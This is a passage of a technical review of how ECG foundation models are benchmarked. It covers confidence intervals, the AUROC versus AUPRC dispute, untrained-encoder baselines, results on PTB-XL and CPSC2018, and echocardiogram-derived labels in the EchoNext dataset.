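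The size of a gap between two models' scores is a poor guide to whether the gap is real. *MS-ECG-FM* (Lewis, Chiu et al., 2026) tested six encoders on groups of related diagnoses. The gap between the best two models on conduction disturbances was significant at only 0.9 points (AUROC × 100), but a 2.5-point gap between the best model and an untrained encoder on hypertrophy was not. Two of the four hypertrophy labels listed have only 10 and 12 positive cases, while every conduction label listed has at least 54.

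Lewis and colleagues also resampled patients instead of ECGs. Recordings from one person resemble each other, so ten ECGs from one patient carry less information than ten from different patients, and resampling each ECG separately makes the confidence intervals too narrow. This matters little for EchoNext, whose test set has one ECG per patient. It could matter a good deal for the heart failure forecasts of Berger and colleagues, whose data average about nine ECGs per patient. They describe resampling the test set but do not mention grouping it by patient.

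The bootstrap is also unreliable for the rarest labels. If a label has one positive ECG, about 37% of the resampled sets will not contain it, and those sets have no AUROC. All the others contain the same positive ECG, so the interval reflects only variation in which negative ECGs are drawn. MERL's interval for "premature complex(es)" is 0.73 to 0.79, which looks precise. The problem is at least visible for the two labels with three positive ECGs, and KED's interval for ST elevation runs from 0.30 to 0.94.

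Lunelli and colleagues measured a different kind of noise, the variation between training runs. They trained each model five times with different random seeds and compared the runs with Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than the spread of the runs would explain. All five runs use the same test patients. If only three of those patients are positive cases, the runs can agree closely on a result that would reverse with three different positive patients.

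### When AUROC is close to 1

Complete left bundle branch block widens the QRS complex and is easy to recognise. The PTB-XL SUB test set has 54 positive cases and about 2,100 negative ones. All six encoders that Berger and colleagues compared had very high AUROCs.

| Encoder | AUROC | AUPRC | Negative ECGs ranked above the average positive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BETA | 0.999 | 0.970 | about 2 |
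| KED | 0.998 | 0.949 | about 4 |
| MERL | 0.999 | 0.947 | about 2 |
| Untrained | 0.973 | 0.880 | about 57 |
| HeartLang | 0.993 | 0.867 | about 15 |
| CLOCS | 0.984 | 0.676 | about 34 |

The last column is the number of negative ECGs multiplied by one minus the AUROC. Despite its high AUROC of 0.984, CLOCS on average ranks about 34 people without the block above a patient who has it, and only 54 patients in the test set have it. A doctor working down the list from the top would meet many false alarms, which the AUPRC of 0.676 reflects.

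Part of the problem is that differences between scores near 1 look small. Subtracting AUROC from 1 gives the share of pairs, one case and one non-case, that a model ranks in the wrong order, and CLOCS makes about 16 times as many of these mistakes as D-BETA. CLOCS also scores higher than the untrained encoder on AUROC but much lower on AUPRC. The most likely explanation is that the untrained encoder ranked most true cases at the very top and a few very low, while CLOCS ranked false alarms among the true cases near the top.

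### The dispute over AUPRC

Left bundle branch block illustrates why Berger and colleagues want AUPRC reported beside AUROC. Al-Masud and colleagues keep macro-AUROC as their main measure and cite McDermott and colleagues (2024) to support the claim that it is more reliable.

The argument of McDermott and colleagues turns on how much each measure charges for the same mistake. Both measures equal 1 minus an average penalty, taken over all the positive ECGs:

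- AUROC penalty = negatives ranked above this positive ECG / all negatives
- AUPRC penalty = negatives ranked above this positive ECG / all ECGs ranked at or above it

The two fractions have the same numerator. In AUROC the denominator is fixed, so a false alarm adds the same penalty at each sick patient ranked below it. In AUPRC the denominator is small near the top of the list, so false alarms there add much larger penalties. In the earlier table of five patients, healthy patient A had the highest score, above B and C, who had the disease. A's penalty under AUROC is one third at both B and C. Under AUPRC it is one half at B and one third at C.

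The contrast is greater in a longer list. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 ECGs are positive, and a better model swaps one positive ECG with the negative ECG ranked directly above it. AUROC rises by about 0.0001 wherever the swap occurs in the ranking. AUPRC rises by 0.05 if the swap moves the first positive ECG from second place to first, but by only 0.000004 if it moves the last positive ECG from place 501 to place 500.

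McDermott and colleagues conclude that a disease's rarity alone is no reason to prefer AUPRC, because the choice of metric depends on which mistakes a researcher wants corrected first. They also raise a concern about fairness. If a disease is common among older patients and rare among younger ones, older patients will fill the top of the list, and an improvement for them will raise AUPRC more than an equal improvement for younger patients. A team that selects models by AUPRC could therefore serve younger patients badly without noticing.

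The mathematics is sound, but it supports a narrower claim than the one Al-Masud and colleagues make. It shows that AUPRC is not automatically the better measure for rare diseases, but not that AUROC is more reliable for every purpose. Suppose a hospital can offer 50 extra echocardiograms a month and wants to give them to the patients most likely to be ill. Mistakes among the highest-scoring patients then matter most, so AUPRC is the closer match. If doctors instead want to use a low score to rule out a disease, the most serious mistake is giving a sick patient a low score, which barely affects AUPRC but counts fully in AUROC.

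In the per-label results of Berger and colleagues, the choice of measure seldom changes which encoder leads when there is plenty of data, though it can change how good that encoder looks. PTB-XL SUPER and CPSC2018, the two tasks without rare labels, have 14 labels between them. The same encoder leads on both measures for 12 of the 14, and for the other two the leading models are within 0.002 of each other on AUROC. In PTB-XL SUB, the leader depends on the measure for at least six of the 23 labels, and five of those six have fewer than 80 positive test cases.

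AUPRC is also noisier than AUROC when positive cases are scarce. Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, an extra electrical connection between the atria and the ventricles, has eight positive test cases. MERL's 95% interval on it is 0.85 to 1.00 for AUROC and 0.31 to 0.90 for AUPRC. The argument for AUPRC is therefore strongest for labels like left bundle branch block, which are uncommon but have dozens of test cases.

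Macro-AUPRC is a poor summary metric when chance levels differ widely between labels. In the EchoNext test set, the chance-level AUPRC is 43% for any structural heart disease and 0.4% for a leaking pulmonary valve, so an average across labels would mostly reflect the common ones.

Despite their dispute, both papers say that once a model has a definite use, researchers should report sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off clinicians would apply. Halving all of a model's probabilities would not change its AUROC or AUPRC, but the model would flag fewer patients at a fixed cut-off.

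### Averaging unlike measures

Lunelli and colleagues' BenchECG benchmark includes more than classification, and its overall score is the mean of a model's results over all ten tasks, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The metric is AUROC for most of the classification tasks and for the segmentation task (marking the stretches of a night's recording with interrupted breathing), F1 for finding individual heartbeats, symmetric mean absolute percentage error for estimating age, and the concordance index for mortality. Because the age metric is an error, it has to be flipped before averaging so that higher is better. The concordance index is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gives the higher risk to the one who dies sooner.

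These scores have the same range but mean different things. Guessing gives about 0.5 for AUROC and the concordance index but no fixed value for F1, and percentage error has no natural chance level. A gain of 0.01 on the age task counts as much as a gain of 0.01 on the mortality task, and no clinical reason supports weighting them equally.

The tasks on which the models' scores differ most also have the most effect on the overall result. After fine-tuning, all the foundation models were within 0.008 of each other on PTB-XL, so PTB-XL can change the gap between their BenchECG scores by less than 0.001. On sleep apnoea, xECG, which Lunelli and colleagues built themselves, scored 0.932 and the next foundation model 0.702. Sleep apnoea alone therefore adds about 0.023 to xECG's lead, nearly 30 times the most that PTB-XL could add. xECG can process long recordings, while the other foundation models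 could take in only ten seconds of signal at a time. Handling a whole night's recording is an advantage, but a hospital that only wants to read ten-second ECGs would be wrong to choose xECG based on its overall score of 0.868.

They also report each model's average rank (1.50 for xECG after fine-tuning and 1.20 under linear probing), which avoids adding scores in different units. But a small lead over another model improves a model's rank as much as a large one, provided that both differences are significant in the t-test.

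### Diagnostic groups and performance profiles

Lewis and colleagues propose two replacements for the average score over a dataset. They argue that the average mixes conditions that look nothing alike on an ECG, and that it cannot distinguish a model that is slightly better on most labels from one that is much better on a few.

First, they propose averaging scores within groups of related diagnoses: arrhythmias, conduction disturbances, hypertrophy, infarction, poor blood supply and ST/T changes, structural heart disease, and diagnoses that depend on wave height. For these groups, they use only datasets whose labels clinicians reviewed or whose source reports clinicians wrote, which leaves out CPSC2018 and CSN.

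Scoring diagnoses in groups reveals weaknesses that a dataset average would obscure and that developers can work on. D-BETA scores ten points higher than an untrained encoder on arrhythmias (95.5 against 85.5) but lower on diagnoses that depend on wave height (85.8 against 87.2). Many research teams rescale every ECG to a standard height before training. Lewis and colleagues warn that this easily destroys the voltages that the hypertrophy rules depend on, but they do not test whether it explains D-BETA's result.

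Within a group, the score is still a macro-AUROC, so right ventricular hypertrophy, with 12 positive cases, counts as much as left ventricular hypertrophy, with 214. Each group score also averages fewer labels, so a rare label has more influence than it would in an average over 98 labels.

Their second proposal is the performance profile, a curve borrowed from research on optimisation software. For each threshold τ between 0.5 and 1, it gives the share of labels on which the model's AUROC is above τ:

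F(τ) = number of labels with AUROC above τ / number of labels

The FORM scores of KED and MERL show what this adds.

| Threshold | KED | MERL |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | 8 of 19 labels | 6 of 19 labels |
| above 0.8 | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| above 0.7 | 18 of 19 | 19 of 19 |

KED and MERL have almost identical averages, but KED is excellent on more labels, while MERL has no label below 0.7. Extreme scores also affect the profile less than the average. KED's 0.585 on ST elevation lowers its average by 0.018 relative to MERL's, but in the profile it counts as one label below the higher thresholds, no matter how far below.

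Lewis and colleagues go further and call a model universally better if its curve always lies above another model's. This is too strong, because a profile does not show which labels clear a threshold. For example, if one model scores 0.95 on atrial fibrillation and 0.80 on a narrowed aortic valve, and another scores 0.78 and 0.94, the first model's curve never falls below the second's, but a clinic that screens for valve disease should choose the second model.

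The same threshold is also harder to reach for some labels than for others. Berger and colleagues report a best AUROC of 0.984 for atrial fibrillation in PTB-XL and 0.698 for a leaking aortic valve in EchoNext. A profile over a mix of such labels depends heavily on how many easy ones the benchmark contains. Adding fifty common rhythm labels would raise every model's curve without improving any model.

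## Whether the standard benchmarks can tell models apart

A benchmark can rank encoders only if better encoders score visibly higher than worse ones. One simple check is to see how an untrained encoder scores. Berger and colleagues compared one with five published encoders, and it often beat two of them.

### How the experiment worked

The five encoders cover the main ways of pretraining on ECGs:

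- CLOCS uses contrastive learning, with the two halves of one ECG as the matching pair.
- HeartLang breaks the signal into units and uses masked modelling on them.
- MERL learns to match each ECG to its text report.
- D-BETA does the same matching and also reconstructs the signal and the text.
- KED matches ECGs to reports too, but a language model first adds clinical knowledge to the text.

All five encoders learned from the same dataset, MIMIC-IV, so differences in pretraining data can't explain differences in their scores. Berger and colleagues downloaded the released weights for four of them and retrained the fifth, CLOCS, themselves.

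The sixth encoder was an untrained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. Each layer slides short sets of weights along the signal and outputs a weighted sum at every position. Training normally adjusts these weights, but here they kept their random starting values. The resulting embedding is an arbitrary summary of the ECG, but the same ECG always produces the same numbers. Only the classifier on top learns anything about disease.

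That classifier was a logistic regression. For every label, they tried 16 combinations of settings, kept the one that did best on the validation set, and scored it once on the test set. They repeated this with 1%, 10% and 100% of the training labels. For PTB-XL SUPER, 1% is about 170 ECGs.

### Results on the three datasets

With all the training labels, the macro-AUROCs were:

| Task | Untrained | CLOCS | HeartLang | MERL | KED | D-BETA |
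|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL SUPER | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.901 | 0.909 | 0.893 |
| PTB-XL SUB | 0.834 | 0.803 | 0.836 | 0.905 | 0.920 | 0.899 |
| PTB-XL FORM | 0.756 | 0.715 | 0.707 | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.845 |
| PTB-XL RHYTHM | 0.787 | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.903 | 0.959 | 0.968 |
| CPSC2018 | 0.850 | 0.802 | 0.849 | 0.927 | 0.952 | 0.958 |
| CSN | 0.763 | 0.809 | 0.791 | 0.862 | 0.910 | 0.947 |

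Six tasks and three amounts of training data give 18 comparisons for each pretrained encoder. The untrained encoder outscored HeartLang in 14 of them and CLOCS in 9. It never outscored MERL, KED or D-BETA.

The benchmarks therefore separate strong encoders from weak ones, most clearly on rhythm. D-BETA leads the untrained encoder by 0.181 on RHYTHM and 0.184 on CSN, while KED's lead on SUPER is only 0.048. The same six encoders score closer together on labels from echocardiograms than on any of these tasks.

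Pretraining helped most when labels were scarce. On SUPER, KED scored 0.861 with 1% of the training labels, the same as the untrained encoder scored with all of them. On CPSC2018, D-BETA scored 0.926 with 1% of the labels, while the untrained encoder scored 0.850 with 100%. On RHYTHM with 1%, D-BETA scored 0.834 and the untrained encoder was at chance (0.499). The RHYTHM comparison is shaky because six of the 12 rhythm labels have fewer than 130 positive training ECGs, so a 1% sample would contain about one positive ECG for each of those labels, or none.

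MERL, KED and D-BETA, the three encoders that always beat the untrained one, all learned from text reports, while the two that often lost to it learned from the signal alone. Some of the lead of the first three probably comes from overlap between those reports and the benchmark labels, so it may shrink on endpoints that the reports don't mention.

### What an untrained encoder can pick up

Berger and colleagues suggest that the clinically relevant signal is so obvious that random convolutions do not distort it. They did not test this, but their per-label scores allow a partial check.

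| Label (dataset) | What the reader looks for | Untrained | KED | D-BETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left axis shift (CSN) | relative size of the QRS complex in different leads | 0.974 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Right bundle branch block (CPSC2018) | width and shape of the QRS complex | 0.955 | 0.981 | 0.976 |
| Left ventricular hypertrophy (PTB-XL SUB) | height of the QRS complex | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.862 |
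| Atrial fibrillation (CPSC2018) | irregular beats, no P waves | 0.873 | 0.987 | 0.995 |
| First-degree block (CPSC2018) | gap between the P wave and the QRS complex | 0.774 | 0.987 | 0.993 |
| Premature atrial beats (CPSC2018) | a beat that comes early | 0.706 | 0.861 | 0.927 |

The untrained encoder does well on labels that depend on the size or shape of the QRS complex, but much worse on those that depend on timing or the small P wave. A long gap before the QRS complex is just as obvious to a cardiologist as a wide QRS complex, so the explanation seems to hold for some labels but not others. A likely reason for the difference in performance is that a ResNet averages its output over the whole recording at the end, which keeps the typical shape of a beat but loses much of the information about when each beat occurred.

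AUROC also overstates the untrained encoder's performance on rhythm. For atrial fibrillation in PTB-XL, the encoder's AUROC was 0.858, but its AUPRC was 0.384, compared with 0.955 for D-BETA.

An endpoint can be clinically important even if the untrained encoder scores well on it. Complete left bundle branch block can guide treatment, but it is a poor test of pretraining because the untrained encoder scored 0.973 on it. Premature atrial beats separate the encoders well, though many patients who have them need no treatment.

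The CLOCS result may reflect its training task more than pretraining in general. CLOCS learns to ignore whatever differs between the two halves of a recording, such as a single premature beat. It scored 0.597 on premature atrial beats in CPSC2018, well below the untrained encoder. Berger and colleagues also had to extend the released CLOCS code from one lead to 12, so CLOCS's developers might have got better results.

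### Was the untrained encoder lucky?

To find out whether their baseline was a fluke, Berger and colleagues built 36 more untrained encoders. They varied the sampling rate (100, 250 or 500 Hz), the noise filter (on or off), the voltage rescaling (three options) and the architecture. Half were ResNets and half were vision transformers, which cut the signal into patches and relate the patches to one another.

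| Task | Original untrained encoder | 18 ResNets (mean ± SD) | 18 vision transformers (mean ± SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL SUPER | 0.861 | 0.87 ± 0.01 | 0.76 ± 0.07 |
| PTB-XL SUB | 0.834 | 0.86 ± 0.02 | 0.71 ± 0.08 |
| PTB-XL FORM | 0.756 | 0.76 ± 0.01 | 0.64 ± 0.05 |
| PTB-XL RHYTHM | 0.787 | 0.81 ± 0.03 | 0.68 ± 0.07 |
| CPSC2018 | 0.850 | 0.86 ± 0.01 | 0.73 ± 0.08 |
| CSN | 0.763 | 0.82 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.07 |

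The original encoder's performance was, if anything, unluckily low. On CSN it scored below both CLOCS (0.809) and HeartLang (0.791), but the average untrained ResNet scored slightly above both. The average ResNet matched or beat CLOCS on all six tasks and scored below HeartLang only on RHYTHM.

On SUPER, replacing an untrained ResNet with an untrained transformer lowers the score by about 0.11, more than the gap between the best and worst of the five pretrained encoders. Comparing every pretrained model with one untrained ResNet therefore mixes the benefit of pretraining with the suitability of the architecture. A cleaner baseline for each model is an untrained copy of the same network. Lewis and colleagues, who took the idea from Berger's group, used an untrained copy of their own encoder.

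Comparing a pretrained model with a single untrained copy may still not be enough to show that pretraining helped. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) ran similar experiments on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, comparing each pretrained model with an untrained copy. On sleep staging, the untrained copy equalled or beat the pretrained version for three of six models. But the scores of two random initializations of the same untrained network differed by 0.030 on average, and in one case by 0.115. A lead of 0.02 over a single untrained encoder is therefore weak evidence.

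Only 11 of the 28 papers that Berger and colleagues surveyed compared their encoder with an untrained one. The papers on HeartLang, KED and D-BETA did not.

### Fine-tuned models on PTB-XL and CPSC2018

BenchECG, the benchmark by Lunelli and colleagues, tests a separate set of models in a different way. It uses seven public datasets for evaluation and an eighth, CODE-15%, only for training. Its ten tasks are:

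- diagnostic labels in PTB-XL and in CPSC2018,
- classifying single heartbeats in half-hour recordings,
- locating heartbeats at rest and during hard exercise,
- finding sleep apnoea in overnight recordings,
- detecting atrial fibrillation from a wrist sensor that measures blood flow, and
- predicting age, blood test results and death.

Models should not have trained on any of the evaluation datasets. This rule excludes all five pretrained encoders in Berger's experiment because they trained on MIMIC-IV, which is one of those datasets. Lunelli and colleagues compared three published models (ST-MEM, ECG-JEPA and ECGFounder) with their own xECG and a transformer they pretrained the same way. They tested each model with both fine-tuning and linear probing.

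The PTB-XL task uses the same five labels as SUPER.

| Model | PTB-XL, linear probing | PTB-XL, fine-tuning | CPSC2018, linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 0.867 | 0.930 | 0.922 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.902 | 0.923 | 0.961 |
| ECGFounder | 0.917 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Transformer pretrained like xECG | 0.914 | 0.925 | 0.951 |
| xECG | 0.915 | 0.928 | 0.968 |

Lunelli and colleagues found that the models' scores on PTB-XL had a spread of 0.050 with linear probing and 0.008 after fine-tuning, when all the models scored between 0.923 and 0.931. ST-MEM was last with linear probing and tied for first after fine-tuning. On CPSC2018, fine-tuning narrowed the spread from 0.046 to 0.023, and xECG led with 0.981.

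They put these results under the heading "Foundation models solve standard evaluation tasks". They also argue that fine-tuning can hide differences between encoders by overwriting what each learned in pretraining, and that papers that test only on PTB-XL and similar tasks may not be able to measure differences between architectures.

### Why the scores bunch together

Scores can converge because the models have solved the task, which would leave nothing more to measure. A model with an AUROC of 0.93 still ranks about 7% of pairs of positive and negative recordings in the wrong order, so "solved" has to mean that models agree with the labels about as well as a second cardiologist would. Nobody has measured whether they do on PTB-XL.

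Noisy labels would also bunch the scores together. If the disagreements between duplicate recordings in PTB-XL are typical of the dataset, some of the remaining errors are due to wrong labels, and a better model could not remove them. Several cardiologists could relabel the test set to check this. If label noise is the cause, scores should rise on the new labels, and the gap between the better models and the rest should widen.

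The test set may also be too small. It has about 2,150 ECGs, and Berger and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.902 to 0.915 for KED on SUPER. That interval is wider than the 0.008 spread among the fine-tuned models. A paired comparison reduces the uncertainty, but not enough to rank five such close scores reliably. Halving the interval would take roughly four times as many ECGs.

The five broad classes also hide differences between models that show up with finer labels. Al-Masud and colleagues fine-tuned eight foundation models on PTB-XL, and the models differed by 0.034 on the five-class task, SUPER. When they trained the models on all 71 statements and scored only the 19 form labels, the models differed by 0.105. Some of that larger gap is noise from rare labels, but PTB-XL can probably still separate fine-tuned models, though not on SUPER, the task that papers quote most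 often.

Details outside the model can also shift scores by more than 0.008. ST-MEM tied for first on the five SUPER labels when Lunelli and colleagues fine-tuned it (0.930), but came last of eight when Al-Masud and colleagues did (0.901). The two groups trained it differently. For example, Al-Masud's group used 2.5-second segments where the architecture allowed and averaged the predictions. Incomplete downloads can also affect scores. Berger and colleagues found that PhysioNet's recommended download command could skip files without warning, which left them with different incomplete copies of all three datasets on different machines. They repaired the copies, reran everything and reached the same conclusions, but other groups may not have noticed missing files.

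### Does the result depend on linear probing?

One objection to the untrained baseline is that a hospital would fine-tune the encoder. Fine-tuning an untrained encoder is the same as training a network from scratch, so the right comparison would be between a pretrained network and the same network trained from scratch.

There are two comparisons of a pretrained ECG model with the same architecture trained from scratch, and the pretrained model scored higher in both. xECG scored 0.928 on PTB-XL, against 0.891 without pretraining. Al-Masud and colleagues found a smaller gain for ECGFounder, which scored 0.935 on SUPER, against 0.924 without pretraining. On CPSC2018 the gains were 0.030 for xECG and 0.017 for ECGFounder. These gains are modest for models pretrained on about 8 million and 10.7 million ECGs, respectively.

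A more serious problem is that the result of a linear probe depends heavily on how researchers run it. KED is the best example.

| Encoder | Task | Linear probe, Berger and colleagues | Linear probe, Al-Masud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| KED | PTB-XL SUPER | 0.909 | 0.802 |
| MERL | PTB-XL SUPER | 0.901 | 0.887 |
| KED | CPSC2018 | 0.952 | 0.786 |
| MERL | CPSC2018 | 0.927 | 0.914 |

MERL's scores roughly agree between the two papers, but KED is slightly ahead of MERL in one and far behind it in the other. Al-Masud and colleagues trained the linear layer by gradient descent with fixed settings. Berger and colleagues fitted a logistic regression until it converged and could rescale each number in the embedding first. Either difference might explain the gap, but neither group tested this. KED's scores on SUPER differ by 0.107 between the papers, more than twice KED's lead over the untrained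 encoder, so a linear-probe ranking from one paper may not hold in another.

A low linear score can also mean that the encoder contains the information but a linear classifier can't extract it. Al-Masud's ECG-CPC scored 0.863 on SUPER with a linear layer, about the same as Berger's untrained ResNet. It scored 0.919 with a more flexible final layer and the encoder still frozen, and 0.934 after fine-tuning. HeartLang might improve in the same way, but nobody has tried this in these comparisons. The evidence suggests that HeartLang's embeddings are hard to use with a linear classifier, but it doesn't show that pretraining taught the model nothing.

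### The encoders left out, and a stronger baseline

Berger and colleagues chose their five encoders because they covered the main approaches, had public weights or code, and were either widely cited or recent and reported to give the best results. This is a sensible way to check published claims, but it left out some of the strongest models. Al-Masud and colleagues used a linear layer and got 0.924 on SUPER from ECGFounder and 0.911 from ECG-JEPA, both clearly above the untrained ResNet's 0.861. ECG-JEPA was trained on the signal alone, so the poor results for CLOCS and HeartLang do not apply to every encoder trained without text.

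The comparison with S4 is more damaging. Al-Masud's group trained this small network from scratch on the labelled ECGs alone. It has 2.2 million parameters and processes the signal step by step, keeping a running summary of what came before. S4 scored 0.932 on SUPER, higher than any of the frozen encoders in Berger's experiment and six of the eight fine-tuned foundation models. One of those six, HuBERT-ECG, has 97.2 million parameters and was trained on 9.1 million ECGs, but scored 0.908.

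On PTB-XL, pretraining raised xECG's score by 0.037 over the same architecture trained from scratch, but its final score of 0.928 is slightly below S4's. The two scores come from different papers, so the small difference between them means little. Still, it is hard to argue from PTB-XL that xECG's pretraining achieved anything a well-chosen small network couldn't. The evidence for pretraining is stronger on CPSC2018, where four of the eight fine-tuned foundation models beat S4's 0.962, with ECG-JEPA highest at 0.974.

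Comparing a foundation model with an untrained copy of its encoder shows whether pretraining improved the embedding, which matters to researchers who develop pretraining methods. Comparing it with a strong network trained from scratch shows whether a hospital with 17,000 labelled ECGs has reason to use a foundation model. In results so far, the gain on the five SUPER labels is at most 0.003.

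## Labels taken from another measurement: echocardiography, catheterisation and blood tests

On PTB-XL, a small network trained from scratch does about as well as the best foundation models, so it is hard to see what pretraining adds. Detecting disease that no reader can see on the trace might be a better test. For that, researchers need a second examination of the same patient, usually an echocardiogram, and a rule for turning its findings into labels for the ECG.

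### From an echocardiogram to a label

Elias and Finer (2026), in *EchoNext*, describe how their team at Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York made the labels.

1. They selected adults who had a digital 12-lead ECG and an echocardiogram within one year of each other, between 2008 and 2022.
2. They extracted twelve entries from each echocardiogram report. Five are numbers: the ejection fraction, the thickness of two walls of the left ventricle, the estimated pressure in the lung arteries, and the top speed of any blood leaking backwards through the tricuspid valve, on the right side of the heart. Seven are grades such as "mild" or "severe".
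3. They dropped echocardiograms that showed an artificial valve or lacked an ejection fraction or wall thickness.
4. They kept the larger of the two wall thicknesses and turned each of the eleven remaining entries into a yes or no, where "yes" means moderate disease or worse.
5. They added a composite label, structural heart disease, which is positive if any of the eleven is positive.
6. They attached the result to the patient's earlier ECGs. An ECG is positive if it came no more than a year before an echocardiogram that showed disease. If a patient's echocardiograms showed no disease, every ECG before the latest one is negative, however old it is.

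Suppose a patient has an ECG in March and an echocardiogram in June. The ejection fraction is 50%, one wall measures 1.1 cm and the other 1.3 cm, the aortic valve is mildly narrowed, and the report gives no speed for a tricuspid leak. The wall thickness label is positive because 1.3 cm meets the cut-off. That one measurement also makes the composite label positive, although the other ten labels are negative.

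In this example, the missing speed counts as a negative result. This rule makes sense if doctors tend to record only abnormal findings. The EchoNext team had physicians check the charts of 50 cases for each label, and the physicians found at most one error per label, according to *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026).

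A sample of 50 is too small to catch rare errors, though. When Otabor and colleagues applied similar labels to MIMIC-IV, 11.5% of the echocardiograms had a grade for narrowing of the aortic valve. They used measurements of blood flow and valve area to fill in most of the missing grades, and found a narrowed valve in 278 of the 40,606 patients whom the rule would have counted as negative. Those 278 were 0.7% of that group, but about one in eight of all patients in the study with a narrowed valve. The original EchoNext rule also used the speed of blood through the valve, so it probably missed fewer cases.

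The one-year window is long compared with those in other studies.

- *Associations between echocardiographic traits and artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography predictions of heart failure*, from Norway, uses 3 days.
- *Deep Learning Model Using Transfer Learning for Detecting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, from South Korea, uses 14 days.
- PRESENT-SHD, a model for structural heart disease, uses 30 days.

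Isleyen and Bulut (2026), in *The ECG–echocardiography interval in EchoNext-Mini validation*, point out that an echocardiogram many months after the ECG may reflect worsening disease, treatment or a new event, so a label from such a pair is partly a forecast. In the MIMIC-IV study the median gap was two days, so late pairs were a minority there. Users of the public EchoNext data can't check the gap, because the files give only the year of each ECG.

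### EchoNext and the cardiologists

Poterucha, Jing and colleagues published the full EchoNext model in *Nature* in 2025. They developed it on 1,245,273 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from 230,318 patients, according to the medical news site AJMC (2025). The data came from eight hospitals in the NewYork-Presbyterian group. On internal test data, the model's AUROC for the composite label was 0.85.

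The Nature team also compared the model with 13 cardiologists on 150 ECGs. The cardiologists read each ECG with the patient's age, sex and standard measurements, then again with the model's score as well. Abbaoui, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues (2026) describe the test in a review in *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*; three of them, Poterucha, Elias and Avram, also worked on EchoNext.

| Reader | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
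|---|---|---|---|
| EchoNext | 77.3% | 72.6% | 80.7% |
| Cardiologists alone | 64.0% | 61.1% | 66.1% |
| Cardiologists with EchoNext's score | 69.2% | 64.7% | 72.4% |

These percentages imply that 62 of the 150 patients had structural heart disease. A reader who called every ECG negative would therefore have been right 59% of the time, and the cardiologists were only slightly better. They also did worse with the model's help than the model did alone, so they must have overruled it in many cases where it was right.

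The test is weak evidence about cardiologists' ability to diagnose structural disease, because they did not have the patient's medical history and could not examine the patient. They also don't normally train for the task. In *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval*, an announcement from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, Elias says that medical schools taught doctors it was impossible. The test does show that the label contains something other than a reader's opinion of the trace. On PTB-XL, by contrast, a model can't score above the cardiologist whose reading became the label.

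The team also tested the model prospectively in the DISCOVERY trial, on patients who had never had heart imaging. Elias and Finer report that the model found previously undiagnosed disease but give no detection rate.

### What the public dataset contains

The 1.2 million pairs are private. The public release, EchoNext-Mini, has 100,000 ECGs from 36,286 patients at two of the hospitals, and many researchers, including Berger and colleagues, call it simply EchoNext. Anyone who registers and signs a data use agreement can download it. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model*, give the size of each part:

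- 72,475 ECGs from 26,218 patients for training,
- 4,626 ECGs for validation, one per patient, and
- 5,442 ECGs for testing, also one per patient.

The other 17,457 ECGs are in none of the three parts. Each ECG comes with the patient's age and sex and five measurements from the ECG machine, such as heart rate and the width of the QRS complex. The release also includes a baseline model that uses these seven variables as well as the signal. Otabor and colleagues ran it on the test set.

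| Finding | Counts as positive | Share of test patients | AUROC of the baseline model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak left ventricle | ejection fraction 45% or less | 17.7% | 0.852 |
| Thick left ventricle | wall 1.3 cm or more | 19.5% | 0.734 |
| Narrowed aortic valve | moderate or worse | 5.3% | 0.859 |
| Leaking aortic valve | moderate or worse | 1.2% | 0.740 |
| Leaking mitral valve | moderate or worse | 6.2% | 0.806 |
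| Leaking tricuspid valve | moderate or worse | 6.5% | 0.833 |
| Leaking pulmonary valve | moderate or worse | 0.4% | 0.832 |
| Weak right ventricle | moderate or worse | 7.7% | 0.866 |
| Fluid around the heart | moderate or large | 1.3% | 0.766 |
| High pressure in the lung arteries | 45 mmHg or more | 12.8% | 0.770 |
| Fast tricuspid leak | 3.2 m/s or more | 6.9% | 0.754 |
| Any of the above | at least one positive | 42.6% | 0.820 |

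Most labels have far more positive test cases than the rare labels in PTB-XL and CSN. The exception is the leaking pulmonary valve, which has about 20 positive test cases. The release also contains the original measurements, such as ejection fraction, so researchers can set different cut-offs or predict the measurements directly.

### Thick heart muscle on the trace and on ultrasound

Left ventricular hypertrophy is the clearest example of how much the source of a label matters. In PTB-XL the label comes from a reader's judgement of the ECG trace, while in EchoNext-Mini it comes from the thickness of a heart wall on ultrasound.

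In the experiment by Berger and colleagues, linear probes on six encoders reached AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.95 for the PTB-XL label. The EchoNext-Mini baseline, a network trained on echocardiographic labels with the patient's age and sex as extra inputs, reached only 0.734 for wall thickness, its lowest score among the eleven findings.

The datasets come from different hospitals, countries and decades, so the source of the label can't account for the whole gap. But there is a physiological reason to expect a gap in this direction. The voltage at the skin depends on the amount of heart muscle and on how much tissue lies between the heart and the electrode. A thin young person can have tall waves and a normal heart, and in a heavy patient fat can hide the signal of thickened heart muscle. A model that calls the thin person's heart enlarged is marked correct on PTB-XL if the person who read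 the ECG did the same, but it is marked wrong on EchoNext-Mini.

Models can detect some forms of heart wall thickening from an ECG. One is hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a usually inherited disease in which the heart muscle thickens abnormally. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) reviews a model that detected it with an AUROC of 0.96, and with 0.922 in later tests on patients from Bern, Oxford and Seoul. The disease often disturbs the heart's electrical activity in distinctive ways, whereas a wall of 1.3 cm may be the result of years of high blood pressure. If a benchmark describes its endpoint only as "hypertrophy", it is unclear whether the task is to detect the disease or a thick wall.

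### How much the waveform findings reveal about structure

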